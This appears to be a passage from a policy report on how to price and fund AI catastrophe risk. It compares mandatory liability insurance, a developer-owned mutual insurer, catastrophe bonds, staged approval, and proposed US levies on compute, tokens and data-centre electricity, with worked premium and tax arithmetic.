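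Customers may not know whether their policies cover losses from AI. Most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, and brokers have been warned that this could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

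Insurers also lack a good way to tell safe customers from risky ones. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*) that standard cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. If she is right, the checklists that cyber insurers already use will help little with AI. Kenneally's company sells risk data to insurers, so she has a reason to emphasize this problem.

Some insurers sell AI cover. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, mentions Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers now cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI.

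Most of these products and exclusions concern businesses that use AI. The developers of the most advanced models would need much more cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. At that price, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, at least 27 times what a nuclear plant pays per dollar of cover. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million.

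### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout warns against a broad mandate requiring many AI companies to each carry perhaps $100 million of coverage. Insurers would compete for the business, learn from claims as they came in, and exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest AI companies would use *captives*, insurers that they own and that cover only them, so no outsider would assess the risk.

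His own proposal would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would have to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. The insurer could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, all of which liability policies commonly leave out. Captive insurers would not qualify, and the insurer would need a high financial-strength rating.

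Since nobody sells that much cover today, Trout wants the developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. The developers would lend it engineers and get back any surplus. If they could not agree, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. Either way, a single specialist insurer would probably cover all the leading developers and could pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

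If annual premiums were 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. The main weakness of a mutual insurer owned by developers would be that it had only a few, similar customers, who could all face claims at once, just as many of the banks covered by a deposit insurer can fail together in a crisis.

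### Insurers or licensed auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another kind of private oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set safety goals and license private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete for developers' business but could lose their licences if they were too lenient.

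A related US bill, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House of Representatives in July 2026 and would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five such auditors. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 crisis, when companies selling securities could shop around for the highest rating. Weil doubts that licensing auditors would solve this, because the government would need expertise to spot the lenient ones, and its lack of that expertise was the reason for using private auditors.

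He would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. His example is UL, a product-testing company founded in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electricity, then a dangerous new technology. Under his plan, the government would set minimum coverage and check insurers' finances, and insurers would judge which AI systems were safe.

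The difference is smaller than Weil suggests. Developers would choose their insurers too, and would prefer one that charged little and asked few questions. If accidents are rare, an underpriced policy can look profitable for years, and the manager who sold it may have moved on before a claim arrives. Weil's argument is strongest for accidents that happen often enough to cost a careless insurer money every few years. He largely accepts this, and wants public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums would not reflect. Setting minimum cover would also require the government to judge how much harm an AI system could do.

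In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use the example of cyber insurance to question whether insurers could judge individual developers well. By Trout's account, they expect premiums to depend on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industry in which its products are used. A developer could then lower its premium by doing less business, but not by making its models safer.

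Trout concedes that pricing each company's risk will be hard, but thinks a crude premium would still help, because competition pushes developers to release products too fast and too widely. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard. Cyber insurers already do this with companies that let employees log in with only a password. The insurer needs to know that the safeguard works, but not exactly how much it lowers the risk.

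### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers bypass insurers and raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a disaster of a defined kind occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Developers with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay a higher return, but nobody has built one yet.

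The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14% because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. The fund would cover at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. The article suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

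Defining the disaster that triggers a payout is difficult. A court ruling would be an accurate but slow trigger. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, would release the money sooner but might not match the harm done.

The return would also be a poor corrective price. Developers would pay five to seven times the fund's expected loss, partly because an AI disaster would probably also lower technology share prices, and they would pay nothing for damage beyond the fund. The article argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, since it might mean that the danger is greater than developers assume. A failure to sell might also mean that investors did not understand the bonds.

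### A premium of $10 million or $1 billion

Suppose experts agree that an AI system could cause a $100 billion loss, but pessimists put the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and optimists at 1 in 10,000. The *pure premium*, which covers only the expected loss, is $1 billion for the pessimists and $10 million for the optimists.

Averaging the groups' estimates does not settle what premium to charge. An insurer that thinks each group equally likely to be right would charge $505 million, almost all of it because of the pessimists' estimate. If it gave the pessimists only a 10% chance of being right, it would still charge $109 million.

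As with California's wildfire models, an insurer would learn little from quiet years. The chance of ten in a row is 90% if the pessimists are right and 99.9% if the optimists are. After those ten years, an insurer that started out undecided would still give the pessimists a 47.5% chance of being right and charge $480 million. It would need about 300 quiet years to consider the optimists 20 times as likely to be right as the pessimists, and AI systems change within months.

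The useful evidence is about the steps that lead to a disaster. The table shows one way the two groups could have reached their estimates.

| Step | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes a serious attempt in a given year | 50% | 50% |
| The safeguards fail | 20% | 2% |
| The damage reaches $100 billion | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of the disaster | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Testers could try to break the safeguards 1,000 times. If they succeeded 20 times, the failure rate would be about 2%, and the pessimists' premium would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. The two estimates would then differ tenfold instead of a hundredfold. But real attackers may be more skilled than the testers, and each new model would need new tests.

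Near misses would provide evidence about the same step. Weil points to a July 2026 breach, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, that revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment. To estimate the possible damage, an insurer would need to know how many banks, hospitals and power companies rely on the same model. Developers hold much of this information, so an insurer or regulator would probably need a legal right to see it.

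### Losses that no insurer could pay

Even a perfect estimate would leave most of the harm out of the premium. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of the $100 billion loss in a given year is 1 in 100, and the developer carries the $2 billion of cover that Trout proposes. The insurer would pay at most $2 billion, so it needs to charge only $20 million a year for this risk, although the expected harm is $1 billion a year.

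| Cover | Pure premium at 1 in 100 | Pure premium at 1 in 10,000 | Share of expected harm in the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $200,000 | 2% |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $2 million | 20% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | 100% |

Even if the law required more cover, insurers could not supply it. According to Trout, all American property and liability insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of capital to back all their policies. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Weil. An insurer that promised to pay for a disaster of that size would itself be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owed. If a $20 billion claim would already bankrupt the insurer, it would lose no more in a $2 trillion disaster, so it has no reason to charge more for covering the larger disaster.

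Weil suggests several ways to address these losses. Developers could share the cost of a disaster, as reactor owners do. The government could pay part of it, as it would after a large terrorist attack under a federal programme that caps payments at $100 billion a year. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss. If a developer's practices had created a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the award would be $1 billion. The developer would pay before a disaster, while it still could, but a judge would have to estimate the same uncertain probability.

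### Who could set the premium

Competing insurers could revise a premium fastest. Commercial liability policies usually last a year, and Weil proposes that insurers reassess a developer whenever it starts a major training run or releases a model's weights. Requiring a regulator to approve rates in advance, as California does, would remove much of this advantage. Competing insurers would also have the most reason to undercut one another and to exclude from coverage the catastrophes that matter most.

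A mutual would have better information, because its members know the technology. But its members would also be the companies paying the premiums, so they could agree to keep premiums low without capturing a regulator. Each member would have some reason to resist this, since it would help pay for the others' accidents. The requirement for a high financial rating would add an outside check, though the rating agency would know less about AI than the mutual. The members could also all overlook the same risk, as the English water companies did when they all neglected their mains.

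Only a government could charge for losses beyond private capital, because it can credibly promise to cover $100 billion without holding the money in advance. Trout has suggested that the government openly act as insurer of last resort and collect premiums based on risk, which would in effect be a corrective tax. If private insurers covered the first $2 billion in the example, a public body would have to charge for the other $98 billion. The right premium would be $980 million a year if the annual probability of the loss were 1 in 100, and $9.8 million if it were 1 in 10,000.

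Developers would argue for the lower figure, with no future victims there to oppose them. Congress let most American banks pay nothing for deposit insurance for ten years, even though that risk was much less uncertain. A public body could resist this pressure more easily if it published its method and updated the premium every year using test results and near misses. But it would still need an initial premium, and even a compromise of $98 million would be ten times too high or too low, depending on whether the optimists or the pessimists were right. The public body would do better to require specific safeguards and a minimum amount of cover, and to treat the premium for the largest disasters as a supplement to those rules.

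## Levies on computing power and tokens

An insurance premium for an AI disaster depends on a probability that nobody knows. A government can more easily measure the electricity that AI systems consume or the text they produce, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed taxing both.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. A *token* is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A levy could be charged on either, but neither measures harm, so their suitability depends largely on the levy's purpose.

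### Three reasons to charge

Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers began arguing about which tax to use before settling what it should achieve. Faivre and Cen list three possible purposes: discouraging harm, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and paying for oversight. Redistribution includes replacing the payroll taxes that governments would lose if AI took over people's work. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea back to at least 2017, when Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots.

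A levy that replaces payroll tax doesn't require an estimate of harm, but it may require a very high rate. Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $60,000 with an AI service that costs $10,000 a year. At the standard American rate of 15.3%, the employer and the worker had together paid $9,180 in payroll tax. A 2% tax on the AI service raises $200, and recovering the whole loss would take a rate of 92%. (If the worker soon finds a similar job, the government loses very little.)

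About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens and quote a formula for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of the economy's output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share grows from 40% to 70%, the ceiling falls from 46% of output to 26%.

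The table shows what some American lawmakers want to tax and where they would spend the money. Most of the information comes from Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* and Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

| Sponsor | What the tax would fall on | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | Tokens or AI revenue | A public jobs programme |
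| Sen. Ron Wyden (draft) | Data centre operators' gross receipts | Mainly help for people whom AI harms economically |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Data centres' electricity | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | AI companies, partly by their data centres' energy use | Investment in workers |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | "Computational processing" | Workers, infrastructure and environmental repair, in his earlier plan |

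Senator Bernie Sanders has a different aim. His one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would give the public shares in those companies.

Most of these sponsors want money for displaced workers. Casar also has a corrective aim, because his bill would help offset the tax a company saves when it automates a job (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)). In the example, the employer's half of the payroll tax was $4,590, so a $200 tax on the AI service would offset about 4% of that saving.

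These sponsors do not list oversight among the uses of the money, although it would cost less to fund than the uses they do list. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million for 2026. Salinas expects a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. A charge of 0.006 cents per kilowatt-hour on the same electricity would cover the centre's $10 million. An agency could set such a fee by dividing its budget by the number of units charged, without estimating any harm. Tobacco companies already pay fees that help fund the US regulator of their products.

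### A tax on data centres' electricity

An electricity tax would be the easiest of these levies to collect because utilities already meter electricity. Salinas's bill would tax operators of data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and would owe $8.8 million. If its chips and buildings cost $800 million a year and its power $50 million, the tax would add about 1% to its costs, and few developers would cancel a project over an increase of that size.

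An electricity meter does not show whether a server is training a model or streaming a film. This hardly matters for a tax meant to charge for strain on the grid, since both uses cause it, but it matters more for a tax meant to fall on AI.

Timing is a bigger weakness, because a flat rate is the same on a mild night as on the hottest afternoon of the year. AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* recommends that local governments raise the daily rate during energy emergencies such as heatwaves, which would bring the tax closer to the marginal harm.

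Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in America, according to Faivre and Cen. Virginia is better placed than most states to try this, because it already has so many data centres and an operator cannot move a finished building. But new projects can go elsewhere, and if one goes to another state in PJM's territory, Virginia loses the revenue while the regional grid still has to supply the same power. A state tax can therefore raise money from data centres more easily than it can relieve the region's shortage.

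### Counting tokens

Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens at a percentage of their price when a customer buys them. The tax would exempt small AI companies and sales to other businesses. Each country would tax the tokens its own residents buy, wherever the model runs, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

A developer could under-report its tokens, so the plan relies on the cloud company that runs the model to check them in up to three steps:

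1. The cloud company keeps its own record of token use, and the tax authority compares it with the developer's report.
2. If that check fails, the developer pays a *norm* rate, based on the average number of tokens that a model of its type uses per request. Norway has used norm prices to tax oil.
3. If the norm rate doesn't work either, outside auditors examine how the model generates its text.

According to the paper, only the third step would work today. A developer can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, secretly run a cheaper model than the one it reports, or generate hidden "reasoning" tokens that the cloud company doesn't see. Developers would probably resist inspections that exposed their trade secrets.

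The norm rate can also reward developers for failing the first check. If the average request uses 5,000 tokens, a developer that reports 2,000 would pay for 5,000, as intended, but a developer whose requests really use 9,000 could fail the check and also pay for only 5,000. Some companies, such as Google, would also be checking themselves, because they both develop models and run their own data centres.

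Much of this auditing may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, like an ordinary sales tax, the tax authority needs the bill, not the token count. Counting tokens matters when there is no separate bill, such as when a company runs a freely available model on its own chips. For these cases, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips. Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, so someone would have to determine why the company had cut jobs.

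Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) was introduced on 6 August. While unemployment is 5% or less, a company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. Casar told an interviewer that charging the higher amount stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token (TaxProf Blog).

In practice the revenue tax would usually apply. A company that sells $100 million of tokens at their full value would owe $2 million under the token calculation and $3 million under the revenue calculation. The token calculation gives a larger sum only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be if the company sold them to an affiliate below their value. Because the bill would mostly tax revenue, it shares the difficulty that India's royalty plan has in separating AI revenue from the rest of a bundle.

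Kelly's bill uses a stranger unit of processing, defined as "10 kilobytes of binary data" according to a Bloomberg Tax column quoted in Leahey (2026). Kilobytes measure the size of a file, not the work a computer does on it. A short essay is about 10 kilobytes and a photograph might be 5,000, so if the tax followed file size, describing the photograph would be taxed 500 times as much as rewriting the essay.

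### Compute as a measure of risk

A tax on training compute would charge a developer for each arithmetic operation in a training run. Irwin and colleagues think such a tax might be easier to audit than a token tax. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a rough sign of a model's capability and risk, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

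Compute can work as a threshold even if it doesn't work as the base for a charge. A threshold only has to pick out roughly the right models for closer examination. A corrective price has to follow the harm much more closely, so a charge per unit of compute works only if a model trained with twice the compute does about twice the damage.

That relationship breaks down as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. At a levy of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, its developer owes $100 million. The table shows what a later developer would owe for the same capability, depending on how quickly the required compute falls.

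| Yearly fall in compute needed | Levy now | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $100 million | $25 million | $3.1 million |
| Threefold | $100 million | $11.1 million | $412,000 |
| Fivefold | $100 million | $4 million | $32,000 |

A levy that falls threefold each year is a ninth of its original size after two years and 1/243 after five. The danger doesn't shrink with the levy and probably grows, because more developers can afford to train such a model.

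The government could triple the rate every year to compensate. Just before each yearly update, the levy on that capability would be a third of its intended size. With quarterly updates, like those Ofgem makes to its energy price cap, the levy would never fall much below three quarters of its intended size. But the higher rate would also apply to harmless computing. After five years, a developer of weather models that still used the same amount of compute would pay 243 times as much as before.

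Total revenue might not fall, since the leading developers keep using more compute. That would suit a levy meant to raise money, but it wouldn't make the levy a better measure of harm. Developers also use compute to train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a levy on all training would charge them for that too. Faivre and Cen similarly argue that a tax on any form of training could discourage companies from making useful adjustments when they adapt an existing model to a particular job.

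### A price or a limit?

A government could instead cap the amount of computing without setting its price. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) summarise part of his reasoning in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*: a direct limit is better when a small error in the price would cause a large and harmful swing in quantity.

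Suppose developers value the first unit of computing at $12 million in a boom or $8 million in a slump, and each further unit at $50,000 less than the one before. Booms and slumps are equally likely, and the government must choose its rule before it knows which will occur. The table compares the best tax to a 100-unit limit. A loss is the shortfall from the best possible outcome.

| Harm from computing | Best tax per unit | Average loss with the tax | Average loss with the limit |
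|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million for every unit | $5 million | None | $40 million |
| $1 million a unit up to 100 units, then $20 million | $7 million | $160 million | None |

When every unit does the same harm, the tax leads developers to use the right amount in both a boom (140 units) and a slump (60 units). A fixed limit is too tight in the boom and too loose in the slump.

When harm rises steeply past 100 units, the right amount is 100 in both a boom and a slump. A tax high enough to stop developers at 100 in a boom would leave them using only 20 in a slump, and a lower tax would let them exceed 100 in a boom.

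If value and harm both follow straight lines, Weitzman's rule gives the average advantage of a tax over a limit as:

σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

- σ is the standard deviation of the government's error about what computing is worth ($2 million in the example).
- c is how much the value of a unit falls with each extra unit ($0.05 million).
- b is how much the harm from a unit rises with each extra unit (zero when every unit does the same harm).

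With those numbers the formula gives $40 million, as in the top row of the table. When b is larger than c, the result is negative and the limit is better.

Developers could trade permits under the limit, so that the computing went to whoever valued it most. The permits would sell for about $7 million in a boom and $3 million in a slump, and no pricing body would have to calculate those prices. But a few large developers might hoard permits to keep them from rivals, which was one of Ofcom's worries about mobile spectrum. The limit would also become less strict as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the government would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to keep it equally strict.

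A steep threshold favours a limit over a tax only if the government also knows roughly where the threshold is. If harm jumps at 80 units instead of 100, the limit of 100 loses $290 million on average, while the $7 million tax loses $260 million. Nobody has found such a threshold for AI.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

In Weitzman's model, the government doesn't know what the activity is worth to firms, while in Guerreiro and colleagues' AI model, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous the developer thinks its own system is. The developer can sell the system in two periods. It can start with a trial, and a larger trial is more likely to reveal how much the system harms outsiders. After the trial, the developer can sell the system to everyone or withdraw it.

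Suppose a million households would each pay $100 for a new system. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is harmful, in which case each user would cause $2,000 of damage to other people. The developer thinks the chance is 1%. The regulator therefore expects $200 of harm per user, and the developer expects $20.

A tax on realised harm would charge the developer for damage after it happened. The developer expects to pay $20 per user and earn $100, so it releases the system to everyone at once. This tax would fail even though it equals the harm, because the developer doesn't believe it will have to pay. If both sides had the same beliefs, the tax would work, at least for a developer that could pay it.

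A tax on expected harm would charge $200 per user in advance. That stops the immediate release, but the developer may still run a trial, losing $100 on each user, hoping to show that the system is safe and have the tax removed. Suppose a trial's chance of revealing the truth is the square root of the share of households it includes, so a trial with a quarter of households would have a 50% chance. The regulator would choose a trial of 202,500 households. The developer is more confident that the system will prove safe, so it values the trial more and would choose 245,000.

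A tax of $210 per trial user would lead this developer to reduce its trial to 202,500 users. But the right rate for a developer that shares the regulator's view is $200, so at $210 it would run too small a trial. The regulator cannot tell which kind of developer it faces, and every developer would claim to be a pessimist to get the lower rate.

Staged approval avoids the problem. The regulator allows a trial with up to 202,500 households and charges no tax. Each trial user then brings in $100, so both optimistic and pessimistic developers fill the trial. The regulator approves the system if the trial shows that it is safe and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this policy reaches the best outcome in their model, even when developers cannot pay for all the damage they might cause.

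Staged approval can be only slightly better than a tax on expected harm. In the example, the oversized trial lowers the benefit the regulator expects from $20.25 million to $20.05 million, a loss of 1%. After the trial, the model's best tax is either zero or the product's whole price, which amounts to approval or a ban. According to the paper's footnotes, a tax with sudden jumps could match staged approval by taking all the revenue of a developer that ran the wrong trial. The model is therefore a stronger argument against a single steady rate than against taxes in general.

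Its result also depends on several strong assumptions:

- Developers are never more pessimistic than society, and the regulator's estimate of harm is the right one to use. A regulator that was too fearful would block good systems.
- A trial reveals useful information. That is plausible for fraud or misinformation, which would appear in ordinary use, but a trial would rarely reveal a once-in-a-century disaster.
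- Withdrawal ends the harm. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it.
- There is one developer, with no rivals to race against, and its system stays the same between the trial and the release.

Financial regulators already use staged testing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "sandbox" in 2015 in which firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Developers change their AI models every few months, so trials would have to be repeated, and each would take up part of the time before the next version.

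### What economists object to

Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls a tax on computing power "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance, chiefly because it reduces output. Suppose a company can do a job with AI for $95 or another way for $100. A 10% tax raises the cost of using AI to $104.50, so the company chooses the other method. The job then uses $5 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government had taxed the company's profits instead, the company would still have used AI.

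The usual reply is to tax AI only when consumers buy it. *Future tax policy*, by Korinek and Lee Lockwood, separates final services from AI that businesses use in production. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic.) Irwin and colleagues exempt business customers from their token tax for this reason. But the exemption weakens their case that the tax would remove the incentive to replace workers, because an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would not pay it.

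Casar accepts a tax on business inputs. He argues that it would grow as AI use and unemployment grew, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. The objection to taxing inputs is also weak against a levy that corrects harm. If using AI for the job did $10 of damage to other people, the $100 method would be cheaper for society.

Relocation is a bigger problem for some levies than for others. Leddy reports a warning from writers at the Tax Foundation that heavier taxes on American data centres could push investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute has a similar worry about blocking data centres, and would start by removing the subsidies they already receive. A national tax on training compute is also easy to avoid, because a developer can train a model abroad and sell it at home. A token tax is harder to avoid because it depends on where the customer is. But it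 could provoke retaliation, which the United States threatened when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together.

Critics also expect lost growth. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* points out that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes makes them more productive, and a tax on compute falls on both uses. Patel and Gordon think a specific AI tax would slow adoption without raising enough money to solve the government's debt problems. A low rate would limit both the damage and the revenue. Irwin and colleagues would phase the tax in only once AI profits were very large. Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, would instead collect the tax now and save the money for displaced workers until their needs are clearer. Weinberg founded the search company DuckDuckGo, which has said it would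 pay a 10% token tax.

Some economists doubt that anyone can define what is being taxed. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked how a government would "actually identify one token" (Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026)). Casar replies that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. But those counts may not be comparable between companies, because different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The number also varies with the language.

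A tax set as a percentage of the price mostly avoids this problem, but it gives up the steadiness that Irwin and colleagues claim as an advantage of token taxes over compute taxes. If a developer learns to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, a compute tax falls by half, while a fixed charge per token stays the same. But Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax, which would also halve if competition forced the developer to pass on the whole saving and the price halved.

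### Who would set the rate

Congress would write the rates into law under both Casar's and Salinas's bills. Legislatures can set a new tax fairly quickly when they want to, and Faivre and Cen note that a tax bill can sometimes pass the US Senate with a simple majority when other AI rules would need more votes. But legislatures can be slow to revise the rate later. Congress set the federal petrol tax at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993 and had not raised it 30 years later.

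Casar's bill reduces this lag by tying the rate to unemployment figures. Like Ofgem's energy cap, the tax would follow a published number, so companies would have no forecast to dispute. But unemployment is only loosely connected to AI, whereas wholesale gas prices measure what suppliers pay for gas. A recession that AI didn't cause would raise the tax just as AI companies' customers were cutting back, much as the FDIC raised premiums when banks could least afford them. The rate also wouldn't respond if AI held down wages without adding much to unemployment.

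Of these proposals, only the one from Irwin and colleagues includes an independent body. Their commission would decide how many tokens to assume for each type of model and keep the norm rates up to date, perhaps using data from AI companies. The paper does not say how often the commission should revise the rates, how governments should design the commission, or who would choose the percentage that developers pay on the tokens.

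Congress could delegate more than that. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission already resets the charge that telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2025. Ramzanali includes an expansion of that fund among his 34 options. The commission can revise the charge this often because it starts from the fund's expected costs and the companies' revenue. An agency that charged AI developers for its own inspections could set its charge in the same way. To set a corrective rate for compute, however, an agency would first have to estimate the harm, then keep adjusting the estimate as the same compute produced more capable models.
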